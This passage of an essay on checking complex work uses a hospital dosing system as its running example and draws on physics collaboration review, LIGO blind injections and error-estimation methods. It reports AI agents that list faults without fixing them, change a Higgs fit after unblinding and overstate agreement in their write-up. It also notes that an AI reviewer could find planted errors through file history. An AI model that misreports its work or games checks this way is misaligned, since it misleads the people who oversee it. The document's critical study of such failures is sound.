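A whole-system test checks all the joins together, in use. The hospital could connect the real software to a real pump, enter invented patients and measure how much liquid reaches a container. This can reveal parts that interfere with each other. At the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, for example, a data-quality rule removed a test signal. But the hospital can run such a test only once it has a working system, when changes cost more. A wrong result also doesn't show which join caused it, and the final dose can be right even if a handoff is damaged, so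 the testers should record the numbers at each join as well as the final dose.

A check on a join can also go out of date. The measurement of OPERA's fibre was accurate in 2007 and wrong by the end of the following summer. The hospital should repeat at least one trace whenever it updates the software, buys a different pump or changes how nurses record a patient's weight.

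## Review in stages by people outside the team

A pharmacist who has traced doses through the dosing system for months may come to accept its oddities as normal. People who had no part in the work can still find them surprising. This is one reason large collaborations have a series of outsiders read each result before publication.

### One result's path through CDF

Junk and Lyons present the review procedure at CDF, a particle physics experiment at Fermilab, as typical of large collaborations. Suppose a small CDF team has measured how often collisions produce a pair of top quarks.

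The team first presents the whole analysis to a working group of people who study similar questions, led by experienced physicists. The team must also draft a public note that explains the analysis to physicists outside the collaboration. The group looks for flaws in the logic, the data handling and the write-up, and asks questions, some of which take substantial new work to answer. The team later presents again and must answer every question to the group's satisfaction before the group can approve the result. Even after approval, the team must label every figure and number "Preliminary" when it shows them at conferences.

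A team with a preliminary result may not have finished listing the possible sources of error, so it estimates its uncertainty cautiously. Junk and Lyons warn that too much caution can do harm. If the team exaggerates how strongly a calibration error would affect its measurement, a later study that combines several measurements may wrongly conclude that the calibration error is small, which makes the combined result look more precise than it is.

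Next, the team writes a paper, and the collaboration appoints a committee of colleagues who have worked on similar topics but not on this result. The committee often starts early and meets the authors regularly. If the authors change the analysis in response, the working group has to approve the change.

The draft then goes to the whole collaboration for comment. The authors answer the comments and release a new version for another round, until the collaboration agrees to submit the paper. The process often finds even tiny flaws. It can take months or years, although the collaboration can speed it up for an important result by assigning more people. The LHC collaborations publish too many papers for everyone to read them all, so each member institution has to read and comment on a quota. Without a quota, each institution could assume that another was doing the reading.

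Very occasionally, the collaboration cannot agree, and members who still object can ask to have their names taken off the paper. One missing name among hundreds is easy to overlook, but if a large share of members refuse to sign, readers will know something is wrong.

Finally, the journal sends the paper to referees, who often belong to rival collaborations. They sometimes find problems that thousands of authors missed. They also find passages that make sense only to people who attended the meetings. Such unclear documentation can be enough to stop others from reproducing a result.

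The examples in this table are invented, but they show why each stage can catch something that the previous one missed:

| Stage | What the readers add | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Experience of similar analyses | The team forgot a background that misled an earlier team |
| Committee | Time to study the details with the authors | The code does not apply a correction that the note describes |
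| Whole collaboration | Knowledge of every part of the detector | One component was unreliable during the months the team used |
| Journal referees | Distance from the collaboration's habits | Everyone at CDF trusts a simulation that other experiments have found faulty |

### Statistics committees

Some large collaborations also have a statistics committee, which advises every team. Junk and Lyons recommend at least six members, because the questions take time to understand and the members sometimes disagree. They advise teams to consult the committee before starting an analysis, because a flaw in the basic approach is much harder to fix when the collaboration finds it in a finished draft.

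The hardest questions usually concern systematic uncertainties, which come from problems such as a miscalibrated detector and don't necessarily shrink as the experiment collects more data. The committee helps teams decide which ones to include, how large they might be and whether the data can reduce them.

Each collaboration needs its own committee, partly because collaborations keep their unfinished results secret. A rival might also prefer its competitors to report larger uncertainties, which would make their results look less reliable. Fear of such bias has been enough on its own to prevent joint committees. A hospital has less of this problem, because it could ask a university statistician with no stake in the dosing software to review the plan for testing it.

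### Group-think

The known weakness of internal review is group-think. Junk and Lyons describe how a collaboration can repeat the same arguments to itself until it stops questioning them. More internal stages do little to solve this.

Suppose the top-quark analysis and others like it contain 100 errors. Ten of them rest on assumptions that everyone at CDF shares, so no internal reader will question them. Each of four internal stages catches half of the other errors that reach it. After all four, about 6 of those 90 remain, plus the 10 shared ones, for a total of about 16. A fifth internal stage would reduce the total to about 13. An equally careful outsider who does not share the assumptions would catch half of all the remaining errors and reduce the total to about 8.

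Referees provide that outside view, but only after the paper is finished. By then the authors have strong reasons to defend their choices, and changing a basic one might mean redoing years of work.

### Inviting the critics early

The Large-Area Picosecond Photodetector (LAPPD) collaboration brought in outside reviewers while the work was under way. It formed in 2009 to build large, flat light detectors that could time the arrival of a single photon to within 50 trillionths of a second. The work combined glass-making, chemistry, vacuum engineering and electronics, and the members came from national laboratories, universities and companies.

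*A Brief Technical History of the Large-Area Picosecond Photodetector (LAPPD) Collaboration* (Adams, Attenkofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a separate "Godparent" review panel for each of four research areas. The panels met twice a year, at different times from the collaboration's own meetings, and the researchers had to reply to the panels' reports in writing.

Each panel included outside experts and LAPPD members who worked in other areas. The members could explain why the project had departed from usual practice. Without such explanations, outsiders can waste a lot of time objecting to choices made for good reasons. The organisers also tried to include critics of the whole idea. A critic is more likely than a specialist who likes the project to ask whether the detector will ever work, rather than how to improve a coating.

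Adams and colleagues don't report what the panels caught, so the panels' value is hard to measure. Even with the panels, LAPPD had not produced a complete, sealed detector that worked when the collaboration ended in December 2012, though it had achieved many of its technical goals. One reason Adams and colleagues give is that the leadership was slow or unable to move resources from research to production.

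For the dosing system, a similar panel might include a pharmacist from another hospital, a nurse from a ward that won't use the software, and a doctor who thinks software should not choose doses. The panel should meet while the hospital can still change the design.

### A review committee of AI agents

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* describes an attempt to copy a collaboration's review with AI. Eric Moreno and colleagues at MIT published it in March 2026 and revised it in June. From a short request for a measurement, AI agents in their framework, Just Furnish Context, plan the analysis, write the code, run it and draft the paper. The agents used public data from CMS and from ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors at LEP.

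The work goes through seven phases, from choosing a strategy to writing the final report. Each phase must produce a written document and pass a review before the next can begin. Six agents can take part in a review, although most phases use fewer:

- The physics reviewer acts like a senior member of the collaboration and judges whether the physics makes sense.
- The critical reviewer works through detailed checklists. It also compares the analysis with published ones and asks what a competing group would have included.
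- The constructive reviewer suggests improvements and other approaches.
- The plot validator runs programs that look for impossible values, such as a negative number of events.
- The rendering reviewer inspects the layout of the final document.
- The arbiter reads all the reviews and decides what happens next.

Moreno and colleagues wanted the physics reviewer to judge the work as an external referee would, so it sees only the original request and the document under review, not the framework's instructions, checklists or earlier reviews. If a checklist omits a source of error, an agent that follows it will probably overlook that source too, but the physics reviewer might still think of it.

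The arbiter can pass the work, send it back or refer it to a person, and its verdict is binding. If it sends the work back, the agents must fix every problem that would block publication. The arbiter cannot overrule the plot validator's most serious warnings, which protects the review from an agent that argues persuasively for ignoring an impossible number. However, the framework limits the number of rounds to prevent endless loops, and most phases pass after one or two. CDF instead continued until the collaboration agreed.

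The framework requires only one human decision. After the agents have tested the analysis on a random 10% of the hidden data, the framework stops and gives a physicist a summary, a checklist and the reviewers' verdict. The physicist can approve the full unblinding, request changes or stop the analysis. This puts human judgement at an important point, but the system under review prepares the summary, and a busy physicist could approve the unblinding without opening the code.

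This structure looks much like a collaboration's, but the agents that analyze, review and decide all use the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Withholding the checklists from the physics reviewer changes its information but not its training. When six AI reviewers independently made the same general criticism of a set of analyses, Moreno and colleagues took this as a sign that the criticism did not come from one reviewer's bias. The criticism could still have come from a bias that all six shared, just as a whole collaboration can share a wrong assumption. Using another company's model for some reviewers would probably help only a little.

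### How close the agents came

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' values with published ones. The last column shows the ratio of the agents' uncertainty to the published uncertainty.

| Quantity | Published | Agents | Difference in standard deviations | Ratio of uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.189 ± 0.003 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.495 ± 0.004 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
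| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nb) | 41.56 ± 0.06 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.864 ± 0.171 | −0.7 | 21 |
| Share of hadronic Z decays to bottom quarks | 0.216 ± 0.001 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Asymmetry in bottom-quark directions | 0.093 ± 0.005 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²) | 0.233 ± 0.001 | 0.237 ± 0.005 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
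| Strength of the strong force | 0.118 ± 0.001 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

Eight of the nine values are within two standard deviations of the published ones, which is impressive for a system that started from a short request. But large uncertainties make agreement easier. The agents' number of neutrino types could have been anywhere between about 2.64 and 3.33 and still been within two standard deviations. The agents' uncertainty was less than three times the published one for only two values, and one of these, the width of the Z boson, differs from the published value by 3.4 standard deviations. This suggests that the agents made a mistake or underestimated their uncertainty.

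The agents also had to survey published analyses before choosing a strategy, so they could have known what answer to expect. And because they reanalysed data from the same detectors, some chance fluctuations could affect both the new and the published values in the same way.

The framework also measured something with no earlier result to compare it with: a pattern of radiation inside jets, called the Lund jet plane, which physicists had previously measured only in proton collisions. The agents analyzed about 1.3 million electron-positron collisions recorded by ALEPH and found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 splittings in each half of a collision. Two other methods of correcting for the detector agreed to within 0.2%, but all these methods relied on the same detailed simulation of the detector, so comparing them could not reveal a fault in that simulation. The project's web page, also titled *AI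 Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, noted in March that the analyses had not been through a traditional collaboration review, which would be the obvious place to question the simulation.

### What the AI reviewers caught

The AI reviewers found several serious problems. In one analysis, a table of uncertainties was mathematically unsuitable for the test that used it. In an earlier version of the Higgs analysis, Z bosons decaying to muons had contaminated one sample. Elsewhere, an approximate theory had inflated the estimated strength of the strong force. The reviewers also caught an overstated claim.

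The agents often described a fault correctly in a limitations section but didn't fix it. Moreno and colleagues remark that a person would have fixed the muon contamination before writing 55 pages around it. A reader could easily mistake such a section for evidence that the agents had dealt with the faults it lists.

A faulty goodness-of-fit test was more misleading, because an error in the agents' version made every fit look near-perfect. Such a test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch between the data and the model at least as large as the one observed. If the models are right, these probabilities should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so about one fit in ten should score below 0.1. A long run of scores close to 1 is therefore a warning, but a reviewer who sees one fit at a time may find each score reassuring. With a corrected test, the final Higgs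 fit scored 0.065, just above the common cut-off of 0.05.

AI reviewers seem to be good at reading code, which human reviewers often have no time for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding possible problems in the code. One thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI had done better only on the code.

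Physicists still catch errors that agents miss. *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* lists 64 errors that its authors found in the records of their AI sessions. Agents that could look at plots still sometimes missed defects obvious to an experienced physicist, such as a background drawn at the wrong scale. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a study for a proposed collider, a physicist corrected an AI system's factor-of-two error and its circular argument about how to monitor an instrument.

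*Collider-Bench* (2026) suggests where people's time is best spent. It tests whether agents can reproduce published LHC searches, and no agent reliably beat a physicist supervising Claude Code. The agent wrote most of the code. The physicist supervised it much more closely than a single approval near the end would allow, choosing the next step, checking whether the results were plausible, and deciding whether a mismatch came from the simulated detector or from a bug.

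### The Higgs fit that changed after unblinding

The Higgs analysis measured how often Higgs bosons decay to pairs of particles called tau leptons. Its result is a signal strength, which is 1 if standard theory is right and 0 if there is no signal. When the agents unblinded the data, they got 0.34 ± 1.20. After the fit was changed, the result became 1.20 ± 1.13.

There are good arguments for the revised fit. It measures the background from top quarks with control samples rich in top quarks, and these contained only about 65% as much of this background as the simulation predicted. A fit that relied on the simulation would subtract too many background events and could make the Higgs signal look too small. This reason for revising the fit doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to find. Physicists also shouldn't publish a fit they know to be wrong just because they chose it blind.

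The agents then rebuilt the final model in Combine, the CMS collaboration's statistics program. It gave a signal strength of 1.17, compared with 1.19 from the original program when both used the same method. This makes a calculation error unlikely. But both programs used the same model, so their agreement cannot show whether the agents should have chosen it.

A human committee should still question the change because of when it happened and because it moved the result closer to the expected value of 1. The first value was 0.66 below 1, and the second is 0.20 above it. Experimenters who look for mistakes only when a result seems wrong can produce this pattern without being dishonest. Junk and Lyons describe a standard under which an analysis is not fully blind if any step changes after unblinding.

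The result moved by 0.86, nearly four times the 0.23 of the final uncertainty that comes from random variation in the data, so the choice of fit affected the answer more than chance did. Possible errors in the model and calibration account for 1.10 of the final uncertainty.

Both results are also compatible with standard theory and with no signal at all. Even 0.34 is only about half a standard deviation below 1, so it gave no strong reason to suspect a fault. The later agreement is equally weak evidence that the fault is gone. The agents claim more in their own write-up, where they say the result "lands directly on" the published value. They report only the final number there, although the main paper discloses the earlier one.

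A committee could ask who proposed the change, whether they had seen the 0.34 result, and which other changes they had tried. It should also ask whether anyone would have looked for a problem if the first result had been 1.20. Control samples are available before unblinding, so the committee would want to know whether the agents could have settled the fit then.

To help answer these questions, the committee could run both versions of the fit on thousands of simulated experiments with a known signal strength, using the amount of top-quark background seen in the control samples. If the old version's estimates were too low on average and the new version's were not, that would justify the change whatever the real data showed. The agents used only about 11.5 of the 19.7 units of data in the published CMS analysis. If the remaining data were available, the revised fit could be frozen and run on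 them.

The agents had more human help than a single approval suggests. In the earlier version of the analysis, the signal strength had an uncertainty of 5.6, which a person would have reduced by sorting the events into categories. The prompt for the later version instructed the agents to use categories and, twice, to apply a strict filter against muons. It also set the size of one uncertainty. Physicists seem to have reviewed the first attempt and put what they learned into the next prompt, much as a working group reviews an analysis and asks the team for changes.

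### Ten hours of work and months of review

Agents need roughly ten hours to carry out an analysis, according to Moreno (2026) in *From Prompts to Publications*, while a physicist may need years. The MIT agents ran on a subscription costing about $200 a month, so neither time nor money would do much to limit the number of analyses.

Suppose a laboratory runs its agents around the clock and gets 17 analyses a week. If four people each spend 40 hours reviewing each one, a week's output takes 2,720 hours to review, which is full-time work for 68 people. Moreno and colleagues welcome the prospect that physics ideas and human review, instead of programming, will limit research. But they warn that nobody can shortcut the checking, and that an analysis with a subtle error may be more dangerous than no analysis because it gives people unearned confidence.

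Speed also removes much of the informal review. Over years of work, a physicist shows plots to colleagues, hears about an old problem with the detector and drops ideas after colleagues point out flaws. When an AI finishes an analysis in ten hours, the formal review may be the first time a person has thought about it.

At CDF, the working group could ask the team why it had chosen a rule and come back to the answer weeks later. The MIT framework, by contrast, starts a new agent for each task and then discards its memory. The written records may explain the choice, but a new agent can only read them or make up a plausible reason. Reviewers should therefore ask it to show where in the records the decision was made.

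On the other hand, agents can greatly speed up the extra work that reviewers request. If a committee member wants to see the result without the events from a faulty part of the detector, an agent may be able to write the code in minutes. Reviewers could then ask for checks that would once have seemed too tedious, though they will still need time to understand the answers.

Agents can reduce the load on reviewers by writing less new code. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, point out that physicists must verify each newly generated program separately, often without an easy way to tell whether it is right. They propose that agents use fixed versions of established tools that experts have already validated. Reviewers would then only have to check that the agent had chosen the right tools, set them up properly and combined them sensibly.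 Collaborations similarly certify a calibration once for everyone. The approach works best for methods that have stopped changing.

The hospital could use AI reviewers to remove simple mistakes before its panel meets, and have the panel review the plan, the design and the test results separately instead of approving everything at the end. It should also release new versions of the dosing software no faster than the panel can properly review them. If the panel can review one version a month, the hospital should not release one every week, however quickly the AI system can write them.

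## Testing the checkers with planted errors

If the hospital's panel finds nothing wrong with the dosing system, the design may be sound, or the panel may have missed its faults. To find out how well the panel checks, someone can secretly insert a few known errors and count how many the panel finds.

Physicists working with the LIGO and Virgo detectors have tested themselves this way while searching for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. Nobody had detected a gravitational wave directly before 2015, so the analysts had no real example to try their methods on.

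### How a blind injection works

In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, the LIGO scientists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein describe how, in 2010, about five people who knew how to fake a signal swore to keep it secret, even from many senior managers. LIGO detects a wave by measuring tiny changes in the distance between two masses. The group could use a magnetic field to nudge one of the masses by about a billionth of a billionth of a metre, much as a real wave would. The nudge left a trace in separate data channels, which everyone else promised not to open.

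The analysts knew only that the injectors might add no fake signals, one or several. According to LIGO, the details went into an envelope that had to stay sealed until the searches were complete. The possibility of no fake signals matters because analysts who knew there was exactly one could have dismissed the first promising signal or stopped looking once they had found it. Kanner and Weinstein recall that people who doubted the detectors were good enough had to take a signal seriously, while those who hoped for a discovery had to consider that it might be fake.

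### A signal hidden by an earthquake

A fake signal planted during LIGO's fifth science run, from 2005 to 2007, showed that one of the collaboration's own data-quality rules could keep a real signal off the main list of candidates. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2010) reports that the planted signal imitated a merger of two objects with 1.1 and 5.1 times the mass of the Sun. Earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at the Louisiana detector at the time. The rule excluded such periods from the main search, so the planted signal was missing from the list.

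The rule was sensible because shaking can produce false signals. It reduced the data from 115.2 days to 101.1, and the analysts planned a second search of the excluded days for anything unusually strong. This would have tested whether they could recover a signal that the rule had removed. But the collaboration revealed the injection's details after the analysts made the main list and before they ran the second search.

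When they did look, the signal stood out in three detectors. It was stronger than any accidental match in their comparison data, so noise would produce one like it less than once in 14 years. Abadie and colleagues think they would probably have pursued it and ruled out the earthquakes as the cause. That seems likely, but they made this judgement after learning the answer. A hospital should therefore keep its list of planted errors sealed until the checkers have also finished checking the material they set aside.

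The injectors had also planted a short burst of a different shape, which this search missed. The search was not designed to find such bursts, so the miss is weak evidence of how well it worked. Likewise, a hospital should not mark down a pharmacologist for missing a planted software bug.

### The Big Dog

On September 16, 2010, an automatic alert woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m. The plots showed the rising "chirp" that physicists expected from two merging objects. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed the signal by phone for about half an hour, then requested robotic telescope observations of the part of the sky it seemed to come from. That area was in the constellation Canis Major, so the collaborations named the event the Big Dog.

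The analysts then estimated how often noise alone could produce such a signal. A real wave reaches both LIGO detectors within about a hundredth of a second, so if analysts shift one detector's data by five seconds, any match with the other must be an accident. They repeated this with many different shifts to build up the equivalent of about 200,000 years of data, and found five accidental matches at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of signal, any of which could have produced a false alarm, they divided the 40,000 years by six and got a rate of roughly one false alarm in 7,000 years.

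The signal was fake, but the collaborations learned this only after they had spent six months checking the instruments, estimating the masses of the objects and writing a paper. About 700 scientists had to agree on the wording, including whether the title should claim a "detection" or only "evidence". A separate committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On March 14, 2011, the laboratory's director opened the envelope and revealed the fake to some 300 people in person and another 100 on video.

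The envelope also disagreed with the analysts' results in two ways. The injectors had meant to imitate a neutron star merging with a black hole, but the analysts had found two black holes, and the intended position was nowhere near Canis Major. Within hours, the collaborations traced both differences to the injectors' software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, their methods gave the right answers. Anyone who had only compared the analysts' results with the envelope would have blamed the analysts for the injectors' mistakes.

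Besides the search software, the exercise tested the night-time alert, the statistics, the arguments over wording and the vote. It also made the collaborations decide for the first time how much evidence was enough. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, they reused the checklist and adapted the committee from 2010. Hundreds of people spent half a year working on a fake signal, although they also developed better ways to measure the masses of merging objects.

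But one success is weak evidence of a high detection rate. A process that catches only half of such signals would have had an even chance of catching this one. To measure the rate, physicists add many simulated signals to the recorded data and count how many the software recovers at each distance. A hospital could similarly test its reviewers on many small planted errors, and occasionally use one serious error to test the whole process up to the decision to stop a launch.

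### An injection nobody had recorded

*GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of LIGO's old data that turned up what looked like two neutron stars merging on June 5, 2007. The team had set out to measure how much search software had improved. Before starting, they removed every injected test signal they could find in the public list and in LIGO's internal records. Their program estimated that noise would produce a candidate as strong as this one less than once in a billion years. Earlier searches could not have found it because they needed a signal in at least two detectors, and only the Louisiana detector was running.

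A burst of noise occurred at the moment of the supposed merger. Fong and colleagues suspected that somebody had faked a signal and cut it off too early, which would cause such a burst. They checked the channels that recorded pushes on the detector's mirrors and found the same signal in the channel that the injectors had used for blind injections. The signal was a faulty injection that nobody had documented, and the operators of the public list added it after Fong and colleagues reported it.

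The program was right that the signal was not noise. But no statistical test of that kind could show whether neutron stars produced the signal or a colleague planted it, and without a written record, physicists had to search data that the public cannot see. The same reanalysis found two other strong candidates. Their channels showed no sign of an injection, and Fong and colleagues draw no conclusion about what they are.

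Doubts about injections can also delay acceptance of a real result. After the first real wave arrived in 2015, a member of the earlier injection team told colleagues that no one had been making blind injections, but they still asked to see the secret channel. It was empty, and the physicist in charge of injections confirmed that none had taken place, so they could quickly rule out an ordinary injection. They then checked dozens of other channels in case someone with a grudge had faked the signal.

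A forgotten error in a dosing system would do more harm than a forgotten signal. Suppose somebody raises the maximum dose from 3,000 mg to 30,000 mg to test the reviewers, then leaves the hospital. Before planting an error, the organiser should record the original text, the altered text, the file and the date, and give a copy of the record to a second person, who should confirm that the reviewers' version contains the error. This check would guard against the kind of mistake the LIGO injectors made. The hospital should plant errors only in a copy of the design and keep that copy away from any pump that treats patients.

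Good records also allow later checkers to reuse a test. Fong and colleagues ran their program on the Big Dog, which the older software had rated as a one-in-7,000-years event. The new program typically reached that level of confidence for simulated signals 3.8 times as far away. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, it could make such detections in a volume of space about 55 times larger. But both programs lost signals in the noise at about the same distance, so the size of the improvement depended on how much confidence a detection required. The results of testing reviewers also depend on how sure they must be before reporting an error, because a reviewer who mentions every slight doubt will find more planted errors than one who reports only what she can prove.

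### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real errors the checkers have missed. Suppose the organiser plants 20 errors in the dosing system's report. The checkers find 12 of these, along with 30 real errors. They have found 60% of the planted errors, so if the real ones are equally hard to find, 30 is also about 60% of the total:

30/0.6 = 50 real errors, of which 20 remain.

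This figure is less precise than it looks. If the checkers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the number of real errors still in the report could be anywhere from about 7 to 53.

Planting more errors would narrow this range, but it would not help if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. People who invent errors may favor ones with an obvious correct version, such as a misplaced decimal point. Suppose the checkers find 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones. The report would then contain 100 real errors, and 70 would remain instead of the estimated 20.

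The other common estimate needs no planted errors, only two checkers who examine the same material without consulting each other. Ecologists count fish in much the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the first checker finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The first checker found 12 of the second's 20 errors, or 60%. If that is also her detection rate for all errors, her 24 errors are 60% of the total:

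24 × 20/12 = 40 errors.

Together they have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, which leaves 8.

This assumes that an error one checker finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some errors are obvious to everyone and others are hard for everyone. The counts in this invented example are the same as before, but the report has 100 errors:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
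|---|---|---|---|
| In the report | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| First checker finds | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Second checker finds | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Both find | about 11 | about 1 | about 12 |

The checkers agree so often because both find most of the obvious errors. In the formula, this agreement implies that they have found nearly everything, so the estimated total is still 40, when in fact 68 errors remain. In the same way, agreement between two AI reviewers with correlated errors could make an organiser think the report is safer than it is.

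If the checkers come from different fields, the estimate can instead be too high. A pharmacologist and a programmer, each concentrating on their own field, might find 24 and 20 errors with only 2 in common. The formula would then give a total of 240, even if the two had found almost all the errors between them. The organiser should therefore use this estimate only for people who are qualified to check the same rows of the claim table, such as two pharmacologists.

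Using both methods can reveal a blind spot. If two pharmacologists appear to have left only 8 errors but both miss the same 9 of 20 planted ones, the organiser should distrust the figure of 8 and look at what the 9 missed errors have in common. If they all concern children's doses, for instance, that would be a reason to bring in a specialist in children's medicine.

### What journal reviewers miss

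Medical journals have planted errors in papers to test their reviewers, with discouraging results. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, reports an experiment by Fiona Godlee and two colleagues. They took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The researchers also randomly assigned the reviewers to groups to test whether hiding the authors' names would improve their reviews, and it did not.

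A larger trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), tested whether training would help by randomly assigning 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. The researchers inserted errors into three papers and sent them to the reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, each paper had nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed it. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors, or about a third.

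Both kinds of training helped at first. According to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones. They took no longer over their reviews and were more likely to recommend rejection. But six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to find errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check particular items probably made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported their research.

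These figures may understate what reviewers can do. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has enough reason to reject a paper and may not list the rest. Journal reviewers also judge a whole paper, usually unpaid, whereas the hospital would pay a specialist to check a few rows in her own field. However, finding one error isn't enough for the hospital, which has to find and fix all the dangerous ones before it can use its design.

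When some errors are harder to find than others, adding reviewers helps less than their average detection rate suggests. If each reviewer had a 33% chance of finding any given error, six reviewers working independently would find about 91% of them (1 − 0.67<sup>6</sup>). But suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding an easy one and a 6% chance of finding a hard one. The average is still 33%, yet six reviewers would find nearly all the easy errors and only 31% of the hard ones, or about 65% overall. The organiser should record which planted errors people miss as well as how many. If all six reviewers miss the same error, a seventh with the same training is unlikely to find it.

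### Planting errors in AI output

People who oversee AI seem to have similar difficulty. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants reached the right answer in only 38% of cases where the AI model had initially been wrong. A panel of specialists might do better, but the experiment used the model's own mistakes, which avoids the risk of planting errors that are too easy.

A hospital could do the same with a task whose answer it already knows. Suppose it has used a thoroughly tested dosing program for another antibiotic for ten years. It could ask the AI system to design that program from scratch, compare the result with the tested version and note every real mistake. It could then give the AI design to reviewers who have not worked on the old program. The mistakes would be as fluent and plausible as those in the vancomycin design, although a very capable system might make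 too few for a useful test.

The organiser would then still have to invent some errors, especially of kinds that rarely occur but would be dangerous. Each should test a particular part of the checking:

| Planted error | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The kidney formula contains a wrong constant | Whether the pharmacologist recalculates the result |
| A real study appears as evidence for a claim it does not support | Whether anyone opens the study |
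| A dose per kilogram appears as a total dose | Whether anyone checks the join between pharmacology and device engineering |
| The report no longer mentions that staff sometimes stop the pump | Whether anyone notices missing information |
| A filter removes the patients with the worst results | Whether anyone examines the excluded data |

An AI system could produce hundreds of these errors with little effort, but it may plant only the kinds it can easily recognise. If the hospital then uses the same model as a reviewer, the model may score better on the planted errors than on real ones. It would be safer for a few people from different fields to choose some of the errors, drawing on faults that have caused trouble in other hospitals.

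An AI reviewer should have no way to look up the answers. If it can open the file's history, it can find every recent change without understanding the report. A difference in writing style could also reveal a planted error. The organiser can reduce these risks by making harmless changes elsewhere and giving the reviewer a fresh copy with no history. The list of planted errors, like the held-back patient records, should be kept on a computer the AI cannot reach.

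Reviewers also need a score for false alarms. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 300 of a report's 1,000 passages, including 18 of the 20 that contain planted errors. It has found 90% of the planted errors, while flagging 300 passages at random would find 30% on average. But specialists would also have to examine the other 282 flagged passages. Some will contain real errors, but if most don't, people may start to ignore the warnings. Giving reviewers some copies without planted errors would also show whether they invent faults because they expect to find some.

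AI reviewers are easier than people to test on large numbers of planted errors. A hospital could test one on 500 errors overnight, with no memory carried over between trials, whereas a pharmacologist would tire and begin to recognise the pattern. The score applies only to the version tested, so the hospital would need to repeat the test when the company updates the model. It should also keep some errors only for testing, because engineers who adjust an AI reviewer until it finds a particular set may not make it better at finding others.

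A test needs more planted errors when the checkers are good. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure, and the same arithmetic applies to planted errors. If checkers miss 25% of errors, the organiser needs 9 planted errors for a 90% chance of seeing at least one miss. If they miss 5%, the organiser needs 45. A panel that finds all 20 planted errors in a test could plausibly still miss as many as 14% of similar errors.

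Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar test, proposed by Chan and colleagues, in which AI developers would check whether their own oversight catches an AI system that has been told to undermine their research. They note that Chan and colleagues concentrate on automated oversight. Such a test could show that the oversight detects sabotage without showing that anyone at the company understands the research.

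## Signing off: who understands the work and who answers for it

Once the panel has finished, someone at the hospital must decide whether to use the dosing system on patients. If it later harms someone, people will ask who approved it and why. The pharmacologist can answer for the kidney formula and the device engineer for the pump, but perhaps nobody can answer for the whole system.

### When nobody can vouch for the whole

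In 2014 the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argued that much scientific research is already in this position. Any study involves many small judgement calls that evidence alone cannot settle, because how much evidence is enough depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose the kidney formula is sometimes wrong by 20%. A pharmacologist who has watched patients die of untreated infections might accept that, but one who has watched kidneys fail might not. Either choice is defensible, but it affects every dose, and the final report may not mention it.

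Members of a small team can ask each other about such choices. In a large collaboration, people at different sites make them separately, according to their own interests and standards. In *Author TBD*, Kukla (2012) calls such medical research radically collaborative and argues that it is, in an important sense, unauthored. One of her examples is a 2011 issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its five research articles had 6 to 27 authors each, most of them writing on behalf of larger groups, with hundreds more collaborators listed in appendices.

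Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla, quoted in Freedman's *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief* (2015), conclude that with interests scattered in this way, it seems no one can vouch for "a coherent justificatory story" about how the study was designed and carried out. This goes further than Hardwig's observation that no member holds all the evidence, because the standards behind the parts may not fit together. The pharmacologist might accept a rough formula because she expects the software to add a safety margin, while the programmer leaves it out because he expects the formula to be cautious.

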